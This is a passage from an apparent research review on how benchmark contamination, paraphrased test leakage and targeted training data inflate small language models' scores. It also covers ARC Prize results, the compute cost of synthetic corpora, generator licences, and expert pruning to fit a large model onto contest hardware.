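*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 clean reasoning traces plus three copies of six whole benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after training on 15,000 clean traces and 61.2% after training on 1.2 million. About 3,700 leaked examples therefore produced more than half the gain that came from using eighty times as much clean data.

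Very small models can memorise a test without learning how to solve its problems. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on text that included up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Ten copies made almost no difference to the scores, but about a hundred brought them close to the maximum. For the largest model, a hundred copies made up only about 2% of the training text. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell to almost zero.

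Text-overlap checks are good at finding copies like these. GPT-3's developers, for example, looked for any run of 13 words that appeared in both the training data and a test. But developers can still miss a file. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public training data for Olmo 3 contained at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which Olmo's developers had published results. The developers have since fixed the error.

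### Paraphrases that pass the check

One GSM8K question, about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day, includes the sentence "She eats three for breakfast every morning". *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) rephrases this as "She consumes three of them for her morning meal". The rest of the question is reworded in the same way, with the same numbers, steps and answer ($18), but a check for ten matching words in a row finds nothing. After a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was trained on paraphrases of the GSM8K test, its GSM8K score rose from 28.7% to 95.3%.

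Benchmark problems can leak into training data by accident. Yang and colleagues found paraphrases of 12.8% of the HumanEval problems in CodeAlpaca, a synthetic dataset generated with GPT-3.5. Presumably GPT-3.5 had been trained on online copies of the problems and reproduced them when prompted for programming exercises.

A developer can find paraphrases by searching for the training examples closest in meaning to each test question and having a strong language model judge each pair. Spiesberger and colleagues did this for Olmo 3 and found at least one example that revealed the solution for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming test, and for every problem in MBPP. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. Many MBPP problems are stock exercises, such as flattening a nested list, that any large collection of code would include, so the MBPP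 result is less alarming than it sounds.

A generator may pass on benchmark knowledge through unrelated text, much as it can pass on a preference for wolves. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teacher models on GPQA science questions, including the test questions. They then trained students with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the teachers' answers to ordinary requests. The students gained 4.8 points on GPQA on average. The smallest student gained 5 points, but none when its teacher had not trained on GPQA. Five points is only about ten questions on this test, so some of the gain could be due to chance. If the effect is real, no filter on the student's data would detect the leak.

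### Practising the format

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes leaked test questions from heavy practice on the same kind of question. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through a fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 can treat the next as a familiar pattern. Overlap checks can't detect such practice, because the training data need not contain any of the test questions. Phi-1's fine-tuning exercises are a likely example of this kind of practice.

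Spiesberger and colleagues measured how far the gains from training on rewritten test questions carry over to other questions and tests. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, with reasoning supplied by a stronger model. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86%, both on that half and on the half they had left out. It didn't change on TrueDetective, a related test, but TrueDetective is a weak control because the model scored barely above guessing on it. Training on rewritten problems from MBPP, a programming test, did transfer, raising the model's score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55% to 67%.

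In a more realistic version of the MuSR experiment, the team mixed four rewrites of each practised question into a set of 10,000 examples, so that rewrites made up 5% of it. Scores on the unpractised half were still 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training. A developer whose seeds or prompts resemble a benchmark could easily produce this much overlap accidentally.

### GSM1k

The most direct way to measure these effects is to write a new test that matches the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K. The researchers paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 questions with a similar number of steps and similar-sized answers. When other people tried to pick the one new question out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. People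 also solved slightly more new questions than old ones in 15 minutes, so a model's lower score on the new questions was unlikely to reflect greater difficulty.

Accuracy fell by up to 8 points on the new questions. Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral models did worse at almost every size. The drop was smaller for Gemma, Yi and CodeLlama, and there was little or none for GPT, Claude and Gemini.

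The Phi result matters most here because the Phi models relied heavily on synthetic text. Phi-2 lost 6 points, which suggests that its GSM8K score was inflated. But it still solved over half of the new questions, about as many as a Llama 2 model with 25 times as many parameters, so most of its advantage for its size was real.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models that dropped most had memorised GSM8K. The probability each model assigned to the test text had a modest rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of its drop, and there were clear exceptions. One of the most overfitted models assigned the text a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8K questions and showed hardly any drop. Developers can also overfit by collecting data that resembles a benchmark, or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it.

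### Contest mathematics since 2025

School arithmetic is now too easy to distinguish between good reasoning models, so researchers have begun looking for leakage in contest problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500 and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. On a newer test from May 2025, neither model completed any.

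This leak affects much of the research on small reasoning models, because so many of them start from Qwen2.5. Comparing two models with the same starting point is still useful, since both have the same leak, but comparing models with different starting points is less reliable. LIMO, for instance, credited better pretraining for Qwen2.5-32B's large lead over Qwen1.5-32B, but memorised questions could explain part of the gap. This is unconfirmed, because Wu and colleagues tested only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models.

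Benchmark leakage can also make a useless training method look effective. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning with random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave a reliable improvement.

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on contests soon after they take place, which makes it the closest current equivalent to GSM1k. It found that models often scored 10% to 20% higher on the 2024 AIME than their results on the 2025 contest would predict. Researchers have since moved on to newer contests. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses the 33 problems from the February 2026 round of HMMT, a student tournament. *BeyondBench* (2025) avoids published questions by generating new algorithmic problems, and has tested 101 models on them, including small ones.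 However, generated problems may all call for the same few methods.

Even without leaked questions, a developer can select training data that suits some tests better than others. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested many small reasoning models under the same conditions. Two of them came from the OpenThoughts project, one fine-tuned on 114,000 traces and its successor on about 1 million:

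| Test | OpenThinker-7B | OpenThinker2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.5% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 71.4% | 87.0% |
| MATH500 | 88.3% | 81.6% |
| Minerva | 37.9% | 33.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 55.6% | 46.9% |

The newer model was much better at the AMC and AIME, two related American contests, and worse at everything else in the table. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this to overfitting through data curation. Copied answers probably don't explain the gain, because the model also improved on the 2025 contest. The data selection may have favoured problems like those in the two contests.

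Most models fine-tuned on traces kept their advantage when retested on the 2025 AIME, while several trained by reinforcement learning improved on the 2024 contest but hardly at all on the 2025 one.

### Familiarity with ARC

Keeping ARC's test tasks hidden prevents models from copying the answers, but models can still train on similar tasks. When testing Gemini 3 Deep Think in late 2025, ARC Prize gave it grids of plain numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The model had evidently been trained on a good deal of ARC data. ARC Prize couldn't tell whether this training was deliberate or how much it helped the model.

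*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC's defining feature as the impossibility of preparing for any of its tasks in advance. But if the hidden tasks are similar enough to the public ones, a model can prepare for this kind of task by practising on public data. Developers of small ARC solvers do this openly when they train on generated puzzles.

A gap between public and hidden scores is one sign of the problem. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq, a startup that builds puzzle solvers on top of commercial models, saw many of those models do much worse on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks than on its public ones. On ARC-AGI-2, Poetiq reported over 60% on the public tasks, and ARC Prize later verified 54% for one of its systems on the semi-private tasks, though the two figures may come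 from different configurations. BARC and HRM showed similar gaps, and CHARM's scores come only from public tasks.

A solver can produce the right grid on a hidden task without having learned the rule, so *PotARCin* tests five other uses of the same rule. A model has to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new input-output pairs follow it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Five leading models solved 63% to 89% of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks in the usual way, but passed all five tests on 21% to 58%. On 50 newly written puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

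Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. If the results were independent, a model that passes each test 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time. But the models were also inconsistent. When a model had written a correct program for a rule and then failed another test, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time. The researchers did not formally study how people would do, so it is hard to say how large a drop to expect from someone who understands the rule.

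Most small ARC solvers output only grids, so they couldn't take all of these tests, but they could attempt several new inputs for each puzzle. Researchers gave GPT-5.4 ten new versions of the tests for 20 puzzles on which it had passed every test, and it failed at least one version for 15 of the puzzles. A similar trial would show how many of its solved puzzles CHARM can solve reliably.

*Compositional-ARC* (2025) tests whether a model can combine familiar grid transformations in new ways. A small model trained to learn new combinations beat general-purpose language models and matched specialised ones that used test-time training. This is more encouraging than CHARM's poor results on new combinations of familiar grid-updating rules. The test is narrow, with grids of one size and only a few transformations, but it suggests that training data can teach a model to recombine what it has learned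 if the examples require it.

### The case for targeted data

A developer may not care whether a skill transfers. If a model only has to answer questions about telecommunications standards, training it on thousands of such questions is sensible, and a test in the same format measures the right thing. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that developers might reasonably try to cover every common task in the training data rather than hope for generalisation, but they want developers to say so when they report scores.

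Public training data, including Olmo 3's, can also contain benchmark questions. Yang and colleagues found that 8% to 18% of HumanEval overlapped with two widely used public corpora. Removing test questions only from the curated set would therefore bias a comparison in favour of the public set.

This defence applies to a model used for the tasks it was trained on. It doesn't support a claim that curated data has made a small model better at reasoning in general. *LittleLearner*'s models did much worse than their controls outside primary-school mathematics, and one ARC model learned to solve puzzles from the generator that made its training data but did not improve on real ARC puzzles.

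### What a fair comparison requires

Both models should have the same design and training compute, with the learning rate tuned separately for each dataset. The compute budget for the model trained on curated data should include the compute used to generate and filter that data. Both models also need equal training on the test's format.

The test questions should be hidden or newer than every model involved, including the generator, which may have been trained on questions that weren't in the small model's training data. If only older tests are available, researchers should search both datasets for paraphrases of the questions, using the same method. Wu and colleagues also recommend repeating an experiment with several model families, so that a leak in one can't determine the result.

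Small tests need repeated runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that a model's AIME score could vary by 5 to 15 points from changing only the random seed, and by up to 8 points between computing clusters. They recommend at least ten runs. More runs don't make up for having only 30 questions, though. A model with a true accuracy of 30% would typically score anywhere from 22% to 38% on such a test, depending on which questions came up. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports large differences between AIME contests from different years, so results from several recent contests are better than many runs on one. Researchers should also train each model more than once, because retesting the same model doesn't show how much the result depends on a lucky training run.

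Finally, evaluators should test both models on a related benchmark that nobody consulted while choosing the data, and on some tasks outside the data's intended scope. The related benchmark is informative only if both models score well above chance on it. The out-of-scope tasks show what the small model lost in exchange for its gains.

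## What curated data costs, and what a larger model does with the same hardware

The developer of a curated dataset pays for people to design it and for computing to write and check it, including the versions that fail. Comparisons of training tokens leave out these costs. The same money could buy more web text for the small model, or time on a larger model that somebody else has already trained.

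### The arithmetic of writing and training

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations. Writing text takes about

2 × G × T

operations, where G is the number of parameters in the generator model and T is the number of tokens it writes. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Training costs three times as much per token because working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic as making the prediction.

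PleIAs generated the SYNTH corpus from Wikipedia articles, using a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters for the queries. If a model of that size generated all of the nearly 80 billion tokens, this took about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, more than three times the roughly 5.6 × 10²⁰ used to train the 594-million-parameter model on 158 billion tokens.

This estimate leaves out discarded outputs, and the model that wrote the answers may have been a different size. It also leaves out the prompts, which take about as much compute per token to process as the answers take to generate. SYNTH has 78 million examples, so prompts of 500 tokens each would increase the estimate by about half.

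| Computing for | Operations (estimated) |
|---|---|
| Training the 594-million-parameter SYNTH model | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Writing SYNTH with a 12-billion-parameter generator | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Training SmolLM2-360M on 4 trillion tokens | 8.6 × 10²¹ |
| Training Qwen3-0.6B on 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Training the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 12 trillion tokens | 8.6 × 10²³ |

The SYNTH model still seems to need less compute than models trained on trillions of tokens when data generation is included, but by a smaller margin. SmolLM2-360M took about 15 times as much compute as the SYNTH model for training alone, and 3.5 times as much when generating SYNTH's data is included. For Qwen3-0.6B, the ratio falls from 230 to about 50.

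*It's All Training* gives two ranges for the saving in tokens, 10 to 140 times in its abstract and 80 to 700 times in its evaluation. The second range fits the mixture-of-experts model, which has 13 billion parameters and trained on only 50 billion tokens. The 594-million-parameter model trained on about 25 times fewer tokens than SmolLM2 and 230 times fewer than Qwen3.

The compute used to generate SYNTH matters most for the controlled comparison, where PleIAs trained the web-data models for the same number of steps as the SYNTH model. With that compute added, the web-data models could have trained on about 700 billion tokens, more than four times as many as they did. Repeating Wikipedia to reach that total would be pointless, but 700 billion tokens of varied, filtered web text would make a much stronger baseline.

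As the last row of the table shows, Google used roughly 1,500 times as much compute to train the generator, Gemma, as PleIAs used to train the student. A developer can reasonably leave that compute out of a budget, because PleIAs didn't pay for it and Google would have trained Gemma anyway. But any argument that data has replaced scale has to account for it, because the data depends on a large model that learned from trillions of tokens.

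### Smaller generators

A smaller generator can write more text for the same money, because the cost of writing is proportional to the generator's size. FinePhrase is about six times as long as SYNTH, but a generator with 1.7 billion parameters could write FinePhrase's 486 billion tokens in about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, slightly less than the estimate for SYNTH. Prompts would add a larger share for FinePhrase than for SYNTH, because each FinePhrase prompt contains a web page.

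Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tested this trade for reasoning data in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*. With the same amount of computing, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model can generate three solutions to a mathematics problem for every one the 27-billion-parameter version generates. The smaller model's solutions covered more problems and were more varied, though more of them reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Models fine-tuned on the smaller model's solutions generally did better than those fine-tuned on the larger model's.

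Later results mostly agree. In Niklaus and colleagues' rephrasing tests, a 27-billion-parameter generator would have needed 27 times as much compute per token as a 1-billion-parameter one for little gain in the average score, though school mathematics did improve. A generator can presumably also be too small, since extra traces from Kopiczko and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter teacher hardly helped.

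### Spreading the cost

A developer can generate a corpus once and train any number of models on it. If ten teams each trained a 594-million-parameter model on SYNTH, each team's share of the cost of generating it would be about a third of its training cost. This is a good reason to publish such datasets and to favour general corpora over those built for one company's product.

A small model also uses less computation every time it runs. On facts from its seed articles, the 594-million-parameter SYNTH model was about as accurate as Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the smaller model saves 6.4 billion operations per token. It has to process about 300 billion tokens, or 600 million answers of 500 tokens each, to save as much computation as it took to write SYNTH.

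A popular phone feature could reach that number quickly, but an internal tool at a small company never would. The company would need another reason to use a small model, such as limited memory, speed or keeping data on its own machines.

### Testing can cost more than building

Rules written as programs take much less computing to produce than text from a language model. Nguyen and Trinh built their corpus of 12,000 puzzle rules in 55.9 hours on 14 CPU workers, without a GPU. After a first attempt to finalise the release failed, an independent audit took another 26 hours on eight workers. The total is about 1,000 worker-hours, a fifth of it for the audit. This excludes the time people spent designing the language, the seven rule families and the checks, which was probably the larger expense.

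Their training runs show how much computing time a failed dataset can use up. The useful round of fine-tuning for the 4-billion-parameter puzzle solver, on real tasks alone, took 10 hours on one L4, a modest data-centre graphics chip. Training on the size-balanced synthetic puzzles, which didn't help, took nearly five times as long on a consumer card. The team also spent about 21 hours on the failed attempt to train the 27-billion-parameter model to answer without reasoning, three times as long as training it on its own traces took.

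Finding out which dataset had worked took far more computing than any of this. Nguyen and Trinh report 189 runs on the hidden tasks, each on four L4 chips for up to twelve hours, for a total of as much as 9,000 chip-hours. Their shorter check on four tasks was a poor substitute because it barely predicted the semi-private score, with a correlation of 0.14 over 49 runs.

Finding a good recipe takes many experiments for text as well. The OpenThoughts procedure and Marin's data mixture each took more than 1,000. Anyone who reuses a published recipe avoids most of this work, as long as the recipe suits the new task.

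### Licences and copyright

The contract for a generator can restrict how a developer uses its output. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all included terms against using their services to develop competing models. A language model trained on such output might fall under these terms even if it is tiny. A puzzle solver that outputs only coloured grids seems less likely to count as a competitor, but the terms don't clearly define which sizes or purposes count as competing.

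Some open-weight models have conditions on using their output to train other models. Under Gemma 3's terms, a model trained on Gemma's output to perform like Gemma counts as a derivative and is subject to the same use restrictions. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed developers to train other models on Llama's output, but they must put "Llama" in the new model's name if they distribute it. Neither the Apache licence for Qwen3 nor the MIT licence for DeepSeek-R1 has such conditions, which is one practical reason to use these models as teachers. Another is that they return their full reasoning, whereas many commercial services return only a summary.

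A provider's terms bind its customer, but it is unclear how far they bind someone who never used the service but later downloads a corpus derived from its output. SYNTH, for example, came from open models that PleIAs had fine-tuned on Gemini's output.

The seeds also raise copyright questions. *It's All Training* notes that copyright covers most crawled web pages, and that the liability has led to removals and confusion over licences. Copyright protects a text's wording and not its facts, so a question and answer about tides carries less risk than a copied article, though a close paraphrase could still count as an adaptation. Wikipedia's licence allows adaptations if they credit the source and carry the same licence. PleIAs used technical standards for its telecommunications model, and the owners of such standards often sell or restrict them.

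### One set of chips, two contests

The ARC Prize contest fixes the hardware, so small and large models can be compared directly. Entries run on four L4 chips for twelve hours, which gives them twelve chip-minutes per hidden task. Chollet and colleagues put the cost of the winning 2025 entry at $0.20 per task.

That entry was NVARC, built around a 4-billion-parameter model trained mostly on synthetic puzzles. It scored 24.03%. NVIDIA could say at the time that its small model had beaten far larger and more expensive models on the benchmark. The result was probably the strongest evidence yet that suitable data can replace size in few-shot reasoning.

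ARC Prize released the 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. The table includes other entries and experiments on ARC-AGI-2. The contest's public leaderboard shows scores on the semi-private tasks, which are hidden.

| System | Parameters | Score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 2025 winner | 4 billion in the main model | 24.03% | Private |
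| Nguyen and Trinh, NVARC's model fine-tuned on real tasks | 4 billion | 33.06% (mean of five runs) | Semi-private |
| Model trained from scratch, 2026 | 76 million | 35.69% | Public leaderboard |
| Nguyen and Trinh, Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 44.03% | Semi-private |
| Nguyen and Trinh, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion before pruning | 56.67% | Semi-private |
| Frieder, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion before pruning | 87.22% | Public leaderboard |
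| Chen, 2026 winner | Not reported | 91.25% | Private |

Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) identifies the model or training data behind Chen's entry. The winning score therefore shows what the hardware can do, but not whether it took a large model. The evidence on model size comes from the two projects that used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

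*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives that model's size as 176 billion parameters, while Nguyen and Trinh give 125 billion. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, the smaller figure covers only the main model, and the larger one includes a lookup table for short sequences of tokens, which has another 51 billion parameters.

Flash-Next is a mixture of experts that uses only 6 billion parameters for each token. It therefore does about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token as NVARC's model, and less than a quarter as much as Qwen3.8-27B, which uses all its parameters for every token. Flash-Next's total size mainly affects how much memory it needs.

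### Fitting a large model onto small chips

Memory was the main obstacle for Nguyen and Trinh. An L4 has about 22 GiB of usable memory. Even with most parameters compressed to four bits, Flash-Next's weights filled about 17 GiB on each chip. Most of the remaining space had to hold the cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in each unfinished attempt.

With so little cache, the system could run at most 19 attempts at once. The team's simulation predicted that about 160 of the 343 hidden test inputs would get no answer. The full model scored 25.00%, partly because a software fault kept restarting attempts that ran for more than two hours.

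Nguyen and Trinh made room by removing experts. Each layer has 512, and a router sends each token to 10 of them. Which experts look dispensable depends on the text used to measure them, so pruning also involves choosing data. REAP, a published method, ranks each expert by the average strength of its contribution to the tokens it receives. Another developer had applied REAP to about 686,000 tokens of programming work and published pruned versions of Flash-Next. Nguyen and Trinh took their starting lists of experts from those versions. They also recorded which experts the model used most while solving 60 ARC training tasks.

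| Experts kept per layer | How they chose them | Correct attempts out of 246 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | All | 78 |
| 384 | Contribution on programming text | 87 |
| 288 | Contribution on programming text | 66 |
| 288 | Frequency of use on ARC tasks | 58 |
| 288 | The programming list, with up to 16 little-used experts per layer exchanged | 80 |

Removing a quarter of the experts did no measurable harm. The difference between 78 and 87 could be due to chance, since the attempts cover only 82 inputs, each tried three times. When more experts were removed, the list based purely on the target task did worst, and the best list was based on general programming data with small corrections from ARC data. The team chose among the lists using these same inputs, so the better lists' scores are somewhat inflated.

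Pruning also did damage that this test couldn't detect. With 288 experts per layer, 37.6% of the Python programs the model wrote in a later test failed to compile. Adding back eight experts per layer, chosen mostly because the model used them when writing programs, reduced that to 5.5%. The final version had 296 experts per layer and about 74 billion parameters in the main model. With other savings, it had room to run 56 attempts at once.

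The semi-private score rose to 32.64% with 384 experts, then to 44.17% with 288 and 53.33% with 296. The best run, which scored 56.67%, also let the model test its programs on the demonstrations and revise them. Most steps changed several things at once, so the gain from each change is uncertain. For example, fixing the restart fault coincided with the move to 288 experts.

### How much of the gain came from size

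Nguyen and Trinh treat the 12.6-point gap between their two reasoning systems as a difference between systems, not models, and their other tests support this caution. Flash-Next scored 49.31% and the 27-billion-parameter model scored 49.86% when both had no time limit and two attempts of up to 64,000 tokens at each public evaluation input.

Flash-Next did better when it could think for longer. With up to 96,000 tokens, it solved an average of 26 of 82 inputs, compared with 13 for the fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter model. But 37 of those inputs were included because models from the 27-billion-parameter line had never solved them, which gives Flash-Next an advantage.

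The surrounding software made an even larger difference. Frieder used the same base model on the same four chips and scored 30 points higher than Nguyen and Trinh. In Frieder's system, several agents independently write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder compressed the experts to three bits per parameter, then used distillation to limit the loss in quality. One of the selected entries also used weights trained by reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

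Some of those choices are data curation. Frieder's system records the agents' complete attempts, which supply training data for distillation and reinforcement learning. Qwen's developers also chose the base model's training data, which may well include ARC puzzles, as Gemini 3's evidently did. The contest therefore compares a small model trained narrowly on puzzles with a large one that has learned to reason, program and use tools from much broader data, rather than comparing curated data with size alone.

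Broader training now works much better on these tasks. NVARC's model can only output grids, so it can't write a rule as a program and check it against the demonstrations. Its best average after further training is still 11 points below the 27-billion-parameter system's score.

### Where the small model remains the better purchase

Small solvers have also improved. The 76-million-parameter model in Faisal's report scored 35.69%, while NVARC, with about 50 times as many parameters, scored 27.64% on the previous year's public leaderboard. Faisal gives no details of the smaller model's training data, so the improvement could come from generated puzzles, a better network or longer test-time training.

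A small model doesn't save money, though, if it needs a lot of extra computation to answer. NVARC's model trains on each puzzle before answering, and in Nguyen and Trinh's runs it took 9 to 23 minutes of one chip's time per task. It used up the contest's budget, as the larger models did.

Hand-written knowledge is another option for someone with very little computing power. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program that searches for short rules and uses no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of CPU time per task at a cost of $0.000035, over 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC. Combined with NVARC, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger had to build in ideas about objects and patterns that a network would learn from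 data, so the saving in computing is partly offset by extra human labour.

Outside a contest, the choice between a small model and a larger one often depends on memory. Nguyen and Trinh's pruned version of Flash-Next still occupies about 90 GiB, roughly half of it in the computer's main memory. A 4-billion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter takes about 2 GB, which fits on a phone.
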